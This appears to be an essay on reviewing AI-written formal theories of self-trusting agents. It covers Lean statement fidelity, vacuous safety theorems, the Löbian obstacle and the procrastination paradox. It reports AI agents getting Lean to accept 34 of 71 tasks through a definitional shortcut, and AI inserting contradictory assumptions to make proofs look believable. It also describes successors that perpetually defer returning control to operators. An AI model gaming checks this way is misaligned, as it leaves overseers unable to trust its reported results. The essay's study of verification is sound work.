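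Nobody needed to understand the proof to do any of this. Rubinstein also wrote a guide to the proof with AI help, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the theorem was true before they had a full account of why. Number theorists can wait for that explanation, but people planning to build a successor by relying on a theorem would need to know sooner which of the theorem's assumptions mattered, so that they could tell whether their system met them.

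Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits on two lines. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the statement.

Even this statement caused some trouble. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version did not exclude *s* = 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta function has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. If that value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero whose real part is not 1/2, and the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. The value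 isn't 0, so the first version turned out to be equivalent to the corrected one.

The whole release, which also proves related results about functions called Dirichlet L-functions, has about twenty lines of statements for a reader to check. The statements are short because Mathlib already defines the terms they use. Sutherland's file with just the five statements and the library material they depend on contains 51,692 declarations. Reviewers could trust these declarations because many people had used and inspected Mathlib for other purposes. They also knew what the hypothesis should say because mathematicians had been stating it for more than 160 years.

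### What a reviewer of a new theory would read

Suppose an AI system delivers a formal theory of how agents can trust their successors. A careful reviewer would start with the main theorems and read every definition they use, then the definitions behind those, until reaching a library that others have vetted. The reviewer would write the theorems in a challenge file, list the axioms and question any beyond the standard three. Finally, they would compile everything in a sandbox and run several checkers. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also recommends checking that the build includes the file with the main theorem, which is easy to forget.

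Rerunning the check mostly requires enough hardware. The Xena post describes trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and quickly running out of memory. The code compiled after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Reading is harder to speed up, and a reviewer who skips it can be wrong about which theorem was proved. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems have code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code proved more than that, so the mistake would be the reader's for assuming that Lean code attached to a paper proves what the paper claims.

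The amount of reading varies widely. Kallel (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, 379 times as much as the statements, which took up 55.6 kilobytes, or roughly twenty printed pages. The statements are much shorter to read than the proofs, but they introduced 218 new definitions, and Kallel concludes that only experts can check them.

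Other statements need much longer definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, even without a proof. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of the company's AI-written library define the theorem's terms. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

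Some of the groundwork for a theory of reflective reasoning already exists. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022), in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, formalised the logic of the provability symbol □, which has Löb's theorem built in. Their program takes a formula in this logic and either proves it or constructs a counterexample. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Solovay's theorem in Lean. Solovay's theorem says that the theorems of this logic are exactly the general laws of provability in arithmetic. An AI could use these definitions in its theory instead of writing its own.

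An AI-produced theory of reflective reasoning would still have to define agents, environments, successors, trust and safety, and reviewers have no long-agreed wording to compare those definitions with. Good results on existing tests provide limited reassurance about new definitions. The public Lean benchmark for AI provers, for instance, favours problems whose statements mostly use definitions already in Mathlib.

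A small mistake in one of the new definitions could let the agent take a disastrous action. Fallenstein and Soares's agent may take an action if it can prove that the action's expected utility is at least that of the default, which is to do nothing. Suppose an action loses 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility contributes −1 to the expected utility, so the total falls without limit. But Mathlib gives an infinite sum the value 0 when it doesn't converge. If doing nothing also has expected utility 0, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, and the agent has a valid proof that it may take the action. A careful author would require the sums to converge. A reviewer who knows the textbook definition of expected utility, but not Mathlib's convention, could easily miss that this requirement is absent.

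### Formal statements that miss their meaning

Some mistakes in a formal statement make it false. Nobody will then find a proof, and the failure may lead someone to the mistake. Other mistakes make the statement weaker than intended, and so easier to prove. These are the greater danger to statement fidelity, because a successful proof does not reveal the mistake.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of each. The intended theorem is that every continuous function on a non-empty compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, attains its maximum there. One Lean version omits the condition that the set is non-empty, which makes it false, because a function on the empty set has no maximum. Another changes the order of the quantifiers. It requires only that for each point *y* there is a point *x* with a value at least as large, rather than one *x* that works for every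 *y*. This version is trivial, because *x* can be *y* itself.

This difference also explains the seemingly circular remark in the Xena post that the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. If an AI system had defined one of the 26 exceptional groups wrongly, the list would probably have missed a real group, and the theorem would have been false and unprovable. A theory of agents has less of this protection because many of its likely mistakes, such as a condition that is too demanding or a definition of "safe" that is too lenient, would make its theorems easier to prove.

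The usual way of producing Lean code with AI can encourage such mistakes. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) points out that if the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, the AI system keeps revising its translation until it passes, and may replace the author's argument in the process. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a case in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks from a group of AI agents without a real proof, because of a shortcut in a definition. A list of axioms would not reveal the shortcut, since a definition isn't an axiom.

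Several studies in 2026 measured how often AI translations go wrong, with very different results. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an AI agent translated individual statements into Lean without having to prove them. Lean accepted 87.2 per cent of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7 per cent met the study's test of faithfulness. People reviewed the translations that failed this test and confirmed most of the failures. By their count, 23.8 per cent of all the translations were well-formed but wrong, which is more than a quarter of those that Lean accepted.

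The system in *Paper2Lean* (2026) did much better. It translated 20 whole papers on optimisation and proved every item. Four human experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers and judged 473 of 494 (95.7 per cent) to be faithful. Lean had accepted complete proofs of all 21 unfaithful statements, which came from seven of the 20 papers. For someone deciding whether to rely on a whole theory, the error rate per paper matters more than the rate per statement, because one wrong statement can undermine the theory if other results depend on it.

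Human experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed Lean versions of theorems from 50 papers in that leading journal. AI models then audited the results and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. For seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as stated because it left out assumptions, mostly trivial ones. The researchers checked these findings by hand and fixed the problems. AI critics are useful for finding such errors, but their audit does not show that the remaining 32 statements are right.

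Another method is to translate the Lean code back into ordinary language. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), an AI program describes the Lean statement without seeing the intended theorem, and the system then compares the description with that theorem. The system first removes the code's comments, because an AI wrote them and they might mislead the judge. Reviewers of a theory of agents could also replace the names, for example changing "Trustworthy" to "P7", to make the definitions easier to read sceptically.

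The AI judges in such systems can be wrong without affecting the proofs. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model judges only how well a Lean statement matches the paper. The model can wrongly label a statement as faithful, but it cannot make an unproved statement count as proved. Reviewers who keep the two judgements apart know that they are trusting the model about the match, not the proof.

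### A safety theorem about no agents

A theorem can also be faithful to its author's words and still be useless. Consider the claim that every consistent agent with complete self-trust is safe. To make it formal, let each agent A reason in a theory T with axioms that a machine can recognise and with enough arithmetic for Löb's theorem. The agent is consistent if T is, and it has complete self-trust if T contains the trust schema for itself. "Safe" can have any definition at all. The proof is short:

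1. Suppose that A is consistent and has complete self-trust.
2. Complete self-trust applies to every sentence, including a contradiction, so T ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥.
3. By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ ⊥, so A is not consistent.
4. This contradicts the first step. Since anything follows from a contradiction, A is safe.

The theorem is vacuously true, because no consistent agent has complete self-trust. In the same way, "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. The proof never uses the definition of "safe", and the same four steps also show that every consistent agent with complete self-trust is unsafe.

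Every check described so far would succeed. The kernels would accept the proof, the axiom list would contain nothing unusual, and comparator would confirm that the theorem matched the challenge. Translating the statement back into English would also reveal no mismatch, because the English claim is vacuous too. The Lean Language Reference says that Lean cannot establish whether a statement is the intended one. Here the statement may even be the intended one, if its author did not know about Löb's theorem.

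Vacuous statements occur in practice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2026 audit of Lean test problems that found hundreds of defects, including statements whose conditions nothing could meet. According to Rute, a simple way for an AI system to make a proof look believable is to place contradictory assumptions just before the theorem, though this had been rare up to the end of 2025.

A reader who knows Löb's theorem will immediately spot the problem with complete self-trust. But a new theory might place a dozen conditions on its agents that are each reasonable alone yet conflict because of a result nobody has proved. Reviewers can try replacing "safe" with its opposite. If the proof still works, the theorem doesn't establish safety. They learn little if the proof breaks, because the original may mention safety in an unnecessary step.

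A better test is to require a second machine-checked theorem stating that some agent meets all the conditions. The claim about complete self-trust would fail this test, because no such theorem could be proved for it. The example also has to be relevant, since an agent that never acts might satisfy every condition without being informative about the agents people plan to build. The second theorem can also be hard to prove, because showing that a consistent agent exists requires proving that its theory is consistent. This can be proved in Lean for ordinary arithmetic, but not for a theory as strong as Lean's own logic.

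### A reflection principle in HOL4

In 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar tried to build part of a theory of reflective reasoning inside a proof assistant. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* describes their attempt to prove a reflection principle, or trust schema, in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). *New paper*, an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Fallenstein worked, explains that they did this because researchers who study self-trust only on paper may misjudge where the practical difficulties lie.

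Kumar and other colleagues had already written a copy of HOL's logic within HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar call the copy inner HOL and the surrounding system outer HOL. The earlier work proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, where a model is a way of giving its symbols meaning. Fallenstein and Kumar then wrote a program that takes a sentence of inner HOL and constructs a model in which it means the same as the corresponding sentence of outer HOL. The program also produces a proof that the meanings match. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in that model, and so φ holds in outer HOL.

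Gödel's theorem prevents HOL from proving this on its own, so Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that taking all the subsets of a smaller set, or combining fewer than that many smaller sets, always gives a set that is still smaller than it. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they cannot prove that such a size exists, but set theorists often study what follows if it does. Fallenstein and Kumar derived their technical requirements from this familiar assumption so that readers could recognise what they were accepting. The assumption appears as a condition in each theorem and not as an axiom, so a list of axioms would not show it.

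Their first result allows only one step of trust. Outer HOL trusts proofs in inner HOL, but those proofs cannot use the extra assumption themselves. For an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself, one step is enough if every version has to keep the same update mechanism. If an update may change that mechanism, one step is not enough, because each version has to justify trusting the next.

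Repeating the step in the obvious way, by letting inner proofs use the same assumption about the same cardinal, would produce a valid theorem with an impossible condition. Fallenstein and Kumar explain that their program would add the condition that the cardinal is smaller than itself. The theorem would then be as empty as the one about complete self-trust.

Their solution, called model polymorphism, uses a series of such cardinals, each larger than the last. Write Safe(t, v) for the claim that system v, along with the versions it allows, stays safe through t updates. Before installing v, the current system requires a proof that, for every number t, the existence of t nested cardinals implies Safe(t, v). By the reflection principle, if such a proof exists and there are t + 1 nested cardinals, then Safe(t, v) is true. Each update uses up one cardinal but leaves one fewer update to justify,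 so every version can impose the same requirement on the next. People still have to assume enough cardinals for every value of t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a still stronger assumption, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, would provide a model in which this holds.

The Löbian obstacle remains, so human users supply an assumption that the system could not prove for itself, and a proof assistant checks everything that follows from it. The example is encouraging for reviewers because the extra assumption is visible and mathematicians have studied it independently of AI.

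The theory on paper had not suggested where the difficulties would be. According to MIRI's announcement, the most important ones came from polymorphism, which lets a single HOL definition serve many types, such as lists of numbers and lists of truth values. The program has to interpret each use separately, and it labels each object with its type so that objects of different types don't become the same set.

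Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, then tried to build a working suggester-verifier agent in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can inspect, program and destroy one another, but produced only a partial proof that it was correct. Every proof from the suggester had to include a copy of Botworld and many other definitions, and the running time of their reflection software grew faster than the number of definitions. They had begun a replacement that treated as many definitions as possible as axioms, which saves computing time but gives a human reviewer more to check. They estimated that finishing the agent would take another four person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the tools it needed. They also postponed any extension to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has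 proved or disproved them.

### The cost of stating what one wants

Four person-years is an estimate of human work, and AI systems that can write millions of lines of Lean should be able to finish such a project much faster. But Kumar and Fallenstein also thought formal proofs about AI systems in general were premature because nobody had clear specifications of what the systems should do, and faster proof-writing would not solve that problem. Wentworth similarly objects that writing a specification can take as much work as writing the code. If people must first state exactly what a trustworthy successor is, they may have to produce much of the theory themselves before a proof assistant is useful.

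The objection is weak for problems like the Riemann hypothesis, where the statement took two lines and the proof took millions. But that comparison leaves out earlier work by others, including the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib. The Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions before anyone starts on a proof, even though mathematicians have long agreed on what it says. For a theory of agents, people would have to settle the concepts as well as write the code.

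An AI system could draft the specification so that people only had to read it, which would certainly save time. But if reviewers do not know how they want to define "safe", they will soon find themselves doing the research they had hoped to delegate. Kallel similarly argues that, in mathematics, better software can reduce how much there is to audit but cannot replace the auditor.

Formalisation can be useful even before a specification is complete, because it makes authors state hidden assumptions. For example, Demski and colleagues assume that an agent's separate choices are already well coordinated. An author writing in prose could pass over that assumption or call it harmless, but in Lean they would have to include it as a condition of the theorem, an axiom or part of a definition. A reviewer could then find it and ask whether any real system satisfies it.

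## When a valid proof supports a false conclusion

Lean can make authors state their assumptions, but it can't ensure that those assumptions are true. An agent can produce valid proofs of false conclusions by reasoning from a false axiom, which may look harmless. In the best-known example from agent foundations, the agent assumes only that its successor reasons correctly.

### An agent that never presses the button

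An agent wants someone to press a button and does not mind when. At each time step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its source code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. Fallenstein and Soares describe how it might reason. If it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have an argument that someone will press it later. Either way someone presses the button, so the agent concludes that waiting is fine.

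The same argument works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who always plans to do a task later.

Their formal version uses the suggester-verifier agent, which departs from its default action only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. There is one possible observation, ô, and there are two actions, 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting. The default is to press. Writing π for the agent's policy, the utilities are:

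EU(ô, 1) = 1

EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, π(ô))

The second line means that waiting is worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth. To be allowed to wait, the agent needs a proof that EU(ô, 0) ≥ 1. If its theory T contains the trust schema for T itself, there is one:

1. At the next step the agent will either press or wait.
2. If it presses, its next choice is worth 1, so waiting now is also worth 1.
3. If it waits, then by its design it has a proof in T that EU(ô, 0) ≥ 1.
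4. By the trust schema, what T proves is true, so EU(ô, 0) ≥ 1.
5. The inequality holds in both cases, so the agent may wait.

Checking the utilities doesn't reveal the mistake. If the agent always waits, the second line reduces to EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, 0), which is true for any value.

An agent that uses ZFC cannot take step 4. It finds no proof, falls back on its default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The limitation that prevents an agent from approving harmless rewrites also prevents it from putting off its task forever, so anyone who removes the limitation has to make sure the paradox doesn't return.

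### An infinite series of theories

In this first version of the paradox, T includes the principle that whatever T proves is true, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent. Reviewers have a good chance of catching this kind of fault, because deriving a single contradiction refutes the theory.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed a subtler arrangement in 2013. Each successor has its own theory in an infinite series T₀, T₁, T₂, …, and each theory contains the trust schema for the next one but not for itself. In the simplest version, the theories can also prove that this trust continues forever, and an argument like Löb's then produces a contradiction. To avoid that, T_n trusts T_(n+1) only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. A routine calculation confirms this condition for any particular n, so each theory trusts the next. But proving the condition for every n at once would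 prove ZFC consistent, which ordinary arithmetic cannot do.

*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) adapts the consistency proof for this series to a closely related one. If ZFC were inconsistent, there would be a smallest number n that encodes a contradiction. The special axiom of T_n would then have no effect, so T_n would be ordinary arithmetic. T_(n−1) would add only trust in ordinary arithmetic, T_(n−2) would add trust in T_(n−1), and so on down to T₀. Such a finite tower is consistent, and ZFC can prove all of this.

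Suppose that T₀ were inconsistent. Then ZFC could prove that T₀ is inconsistent, and from that it could prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too, and so are the other theories in the series.

Yet all the theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's series prove something false. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong found the proof, and Yudkowsky wrote it up in "The Procrastination Paradox", a note listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). The paradox now needs a separate agent for each time step. Agent n waits if T_n proves that some later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it.

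1. From the next agent's code, T_n proves that agent n+1 either presses or has a proof in T_(n+1) that a later agent will.
2. T_n trusts T_(n+1), so in both cases it concludes that some agent after n presses.
3. Agent n therefore waits.
4. The same is true for every n, so nobody ever presses the button.

T₀ proves that someone will press the button, and nobody does. This time there is no contradiction for a reviewer to find.

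### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

A consistent theory can prove this. For each agent, T₀ can check the finite proof that made that agent wait. It therefore proves that agent 1 waits, that agent 2 waits, and so on, with a separate proof for each ordinary number. It also proves that some agent presses. These claims cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers, but a formal proof has finitely many lines, so it can use only finitely many of the claims, and any finite selection is compatible with some later agent pressing.

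A model of a set of axioms is a collection of objects for which the axioms are true. The standard model of arithmetic contains only the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The axioms of arithmetic also have nonstandard models, which contain all these numbers and some extra objects.

New axioms can exclude some extra objects. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, a dialogue for beginners, considers three extra objects arranged in a loop, so that adding 1 three times returns to the start. An axiom that no number equals itself plus 3 rules them out. The usual axioms already exclude such loops, because they include the principle of induction. But no axioms of this kind can exclude every extra object. We can add a name, c, and axioms stating that c is greater than 0, 1, 2 and so on. A contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and for any finite selection, c could be a large enough ordinary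 number. So there is no contradiction, and by another theorem of Gödel's, every consistent theory of this kind has a model. In that model, c is an extra object greater than every ordinary number.

In every model of T₀, the agent that presses the button has a number like c. The claim that some agent presses is true in those models, but real agents act at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and none of them presses.

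A theory is consistent if it has any model, but a theory of arithmetic is sound only if its axioms are true in the standard model. A reviewer who tested T₀ for consistency would find no contradiction and would approve it. An AI system could even supply a correct, machine-checked proof that T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. Running the agents would not refute the theory either, because a million steps without a button press would not rule out a later one.

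The tools Lean users rely on would not detect the fault. The kernel would rightly accept a proof that T₀ proves the sentence "someone will press the button", because T₀ does prove it. The axioms of T₀ would not appear in Lean's list of axioms, since they are part of a definition. The error occurs when a person or an agent infers "someone will press the button" from "T₀ proves that someone will press the button".

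Another attempt to avoid the limits on self-reference led to the same kind of error. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers an infinite series of languages, each able to describe truth in the later ones. The error appears in an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the sentences after it are false. If one of them were true, all the later ones would be false, including the next. But the next one states that all the sentences after it are false, and they would be, so it would also be true. The theory therefore proves that every sentence on the list is false. Viewed from outside the theory, however, if they are all false, then what each one states is correct. The post concludes that such a theory is unlikely to be very useful, even if it is consistent.

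### Probabilities instead of proofs

One might expect an agent that works with probabilities to avoid the paradox, since the Löbian obstacle comes from formal proof. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed a probabilistic approach in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a consistent formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence meaning "This sentence is not true."

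The system in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about those probabilities. If a sentence's probability lies strictly between two numbers, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. If the sentence "my probability is below one half" had a probability below one half, the system would therefore have to raise it to 1. If the probability were above one half, the system would have to lower it to 0. The only stable value is exactly one half. The system then assigns probability 1 to the value being within a millionth of one half, or within any other margin, but only probability one half to the value being slightly below. The paper credits Christiano with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem, which shows that such an assignment should exist but not how to compute it.

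Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the procrastination paradox also affects this system, and Fallenstein and Soares say that it arises "in almost the same form". The system can assign probability 1 to the claim that some agent presses the button, and probability 0 to a press at each particular step. This would be impossible if the only steps were the ordinary ones, because infinitely many zeros add up to zero. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the system can be certain that its probabilities are coherent, but has to assign probability 0 to the combination of that claim and an internal version of its own reflection principle.

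Avoiding Löb's theorem is therefore not enough to avoid the paradox. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the informal argument requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning enough. If an AI system produced a probabilistic theory, reviewers would still have to test it against the button example.

### Systems that assert their own soundness

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes related puzzles about a machine that reasons in a formal system S and may take an action once it has proved some sentence A. In each of them the machine seems to know enough to act, but does not have permission:

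- An assistant that also reasons in S reports that it has proved A. The machine cannot rely on the report and has to check the proof line by line.
- The machine proves that a proof of A exists, and has a method for writing it out, but the proof is astronomically long.
- A says that something is true of every number. The machine proves that it could prove each case, but it cannot conclude that all of them are true.
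- The machine proves that A is either true or provable, but it cannot establish which.

The first two are easily solved by letting the machine act whenever it proves that A is provable. This doesn't solve the other two, and no consistent system of the relevant kind can always draw the missing conclusion in the third. Let case n be the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in S. If n doesn't encode one, a calculation confirms this. If it does, S proves everything, including case n. This argument can be carried out in S, so S proves that every case is provable. If S could also conclude that every case is true, it would prove its own consistency.

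Weaver handles all four with a new term, "assertible", which applies to sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". Because it lacks that rule, Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from proving that all its own theorems are assertible. The machine may act on A once it has proved that A is assertible. Weaver proves that if S is sound, the enlarged system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible.

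That guarantee fails if S is only consistent. One example is ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. This enlarged system is still consistent and still proves that all its theorems are assertible, but it also proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. Every other sentence is then assertible by Weaver's rules, so the machine has permission to do anything.

Delegating actions is harder than accepting an assistant's theorems, because the first agent has to endorse every judgement the second might make. Weaver's solution assigns the agents an infinite list of numbers, each 1 greater than the next. Ordinary counting numbers can't form such a list, because counting down from any of them eventually reaches 0. Weaver also finds "a nonstandard flavor" in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions, and doubts that the problem has any standard solution unless someone poses it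 differently.

### Two partial solutions

One way to keep the theories sound is to limit how many successive rewrites an agent can justify. Fallenstein and Soares start with T₀ = ZFC and form each later theory by adding the trust schema for the one before. All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, the kind of very large infinite size that Fallenstein and Kumar used in HOL4. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is using plain ZFC and can't justify another in this way. These agents might wait seven times before pressing the button, but the last one would press it.

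Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, because the builders have to decide in advance how many rewrites to allow. They prefer the series in Fallenstein's note, where the numbers go up and the rewrites can continue forever. It resembles Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's series, except that each theory asserts only that the next is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, these assertions are all true, so every theory in the series is sound. Each theory proves everything the next one does and a little more, which is why Fallenstein calls the sequence descending in the note's title. The total loss of strength can be small, because from some point on all the theories have the same strength by a standard measure.

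Asserting consistency still provides limited trust. It covers claims that every number meets some condition, if a computer can check the condition for any particular number. Suppose T_(n+1) proved a false claim of this kind. Some number would be a counterexample, and T_(n+1) could also prove that by calculation, which would make T_(n+1) inconsistent. Since T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent, T_n can conclude that the claim is true.

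Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world", provided that a computer could check, for each time *t*, whether the world has survived until then. The goal of pressing a button at some time is different, because it requires only that such a time exist, with no limit on how late. The agent cannot trust its successor to achieve that kind of goal, so it cannot justify waiting. It could trust its successor to press the button within the next hundred steps, but that deadline would also prevent endless delay.

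An agent could avoid destroying the world by never doing anything, but many useful goals require making something happen. Fallenstein and Soares extend the approach to an agent that adds up rewards over time and gives later rewards less and less weight. To show that an action is at least as good as the default, the agent compares finite stretches of time. For each stretch, it takes what the action has already earned, adds the greatest reward that could still follow, and shows that the total is at least what the default earns over any finite stretch. This claim is of the trusted kind. The drawback is that the agent now cares when things happen and treats the sufficiently distant future as almost worthless. Whether that is acceptable is a question about values.

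### Recursion without a base case

The paradox may look like a familiar bug to a programmer. A program that computes f(1) by first computing f(2), f(2) by first computing f(3), and so on, never produces an answer. Programmers fix this by adding a base case, a value at which the program answers directly. Similarly, someone would press the button if the line of successors had a last member, or if every agent had to lower a counter that started at some whole number. Real agents don't have infinitely many time steps anyway.

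The diagnosis is correct. *Self-referential theories* (2020) shows that true theories can state one another's truth if they are arranged in an order where every chain of trust ends. But the counter recreates the descending series, and with it the limit on rewrites that researchers were trying to remove. They want an open-ended series of agents in which each can trust the next, and the paradox shows that this trust can't be unrestricted. People see immediately that someone has to press the button at some particular step, and a theory that permits waiting at every step fails to capture that reasoning.

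A finite lifetime does not make the problem harmless either. An agent that runs for a billion steps without knowing which will be the last could put off pressing the button at every one. A more realistic agent would allow for some chance that its successor fails to press the button, which would give it a reason to press now. It would be sensible for a theory to include this allowance, but reviewers would need to check that it did.

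The same argument works if "press the button" becomes "return control to the operators". Each system would have a valid proof that some later system will return control, but none would ever do it. The operators could never say that the proof had been refuted.

### What to ask about the axioms

Reviewers of an AI-written theory first need to find the axioms that its agents reason from, which may be deep inside a definition. They then need to ask whether those axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, which a consistency proof doesn't settle. If an axiom says that another theory is sound, the same question arises about that theory. An endless chain of trust is a reason for suspicion, but the theories in it can still be sound. Fallenstein's series never ends, yet anyone who believes that ZFC is consistent can prove from outside the series that every theory in it is sound. Reviewers should also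 ask which claims an agent may accept on its successor's word, and check especially carefully any that say something will happen eventually.

The theory cannot answer these questions about itself. If it includes the trust schema for its own proofs, it is inconsistent. It can prove a weaker statement, such as Weaver's claim that all its theorems are assertible, but a theory with a false axiom can prove the same thing about its own theorems. *Self-referential theories* describes one way to relax the limit, in which a true theory can include the statements that it is true and that some program generates its theorems. A machine that knows exactly which program it is can also be truthful, provided it isn't required to know its own truth. This is little help to an agent that has read its own source code and wants to trust that program.

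Proving a logic sound in a stronger theory leaves open whether the stronger theory is sound. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that any agent that uses a logic must already believe, from outside the logic, that it is sound. With this belief, the agent can also accept other agents' proofs in that logic. This explains where the belief has to come from but not whether it is correct. An agent that used Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's T₀ could believe that T₀ is sound and be wrong.

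The choice of axioms also matters for practical proposals. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests that self-modifying programs should have to attach a proof to each modification. A computer could check those proofs, but people would still have to decide which axioms the proofs may use. For the axioms of ordinary arithmetic, they can rely on their understanding of the numbers and on long experience. If an AI system proposed a new axiom about when to trust a successor, they would have to judge the argument for it.

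## How well people check informal proofs

Most results in agent foundations appear as prose proofs, often on a public forum, and researchers rely on one another to notice mistakes. One failure from 2025 is unusually well documented because the authors and the people who refuted them worked through it in the comments on the original post.

### A theorem about resampling

Suppose two rain gauges stand in the same garden, and you can learn almost as much about last night's weather from either one as from both. Someone who reads only the second gauge guesses the weather by working out how likely each kind is given that reading and drawing one at random with those probabilities. Anyone who knows the second reading learns nothing more about the guess from the first, because the guesser never looked at it. It seems obvious that anyone who knows the first reading should likewise learn little more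 about the guess from the second.

In August 2025 Wentworth and a collaborator, David Lorell, published a proof of this in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They write X₁ and X₂ for the two readings and Λ for the weather. Drawing the guess is the resampling, and the redundancy is the fact that each gauge makes the other nearly superfluous. They measure how far a distribution P is from having this property by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution Q that has it exactly:

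D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all outcomes x, and D is zero only if P and Q are the same. The real weather has two such errors, one for each gauge. The theorem is that if both are at most ε, the one remaining error for the guess is at most 9ε.

The proof has three steps:

1. Replace Λ by a variable that equals Λ with a small probability z and otherwise reads "no report". This multiplies every error by z. If some distribution broke the bound, scaling it down would produce one that breaks the bound with errors as small as anyone likes. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for very small errors.
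2. For very small errors, D(P ‖ Q) is approximately 2 Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))². Apart from the factor of 2, this is an ordinary squared distance between two points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities.
3. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality. A path of three segments, each no longer than √ε in suitable units, joins the two distributions that matter. They are therefore at most 3√ε apart, and squaring this gives 9ε.

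The first step is correct. The second uses a standard approximation, but it requires P(x)/Q(x) to be close to 1 for the outcomes that matter, and the scaling in the first step doesn't change that ratio.

For example, suppose an outcome has probability 1/2 under P and 1/8 under Q, and a single other outcome takes up the rest. Scaling by a thousandth reduces the two probabilities to 0.0005 and 0.000125, which are very close together, but the first is still four times the second. For a small scaling factor z, the exact divergence is about 0.318z, while the approximation gives 0.25z, which is about 21 per cent too low however small z becomes. If the ratio were a million instead of four, the approximation would be too low by a factor of more than six.

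Wentworth and Lorell's proof includes a passage on whether their approximation is valid. It correctly shows that the distributions get closer in ordinary distance as the errors shrink, but the proof needs a different kind of closeness.

### How the error surfaced

The theorem stood for about two months. In mid-October Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who were studying the proof, reported a distribution for which the new error was more than 10 times the larger of the old ones, where the theorem allowed at most 9 times. They found it by accident. They wanted numerical support for a tighter bound before trying to improve the proof, and their program kept returning values that the theorem ruled out.

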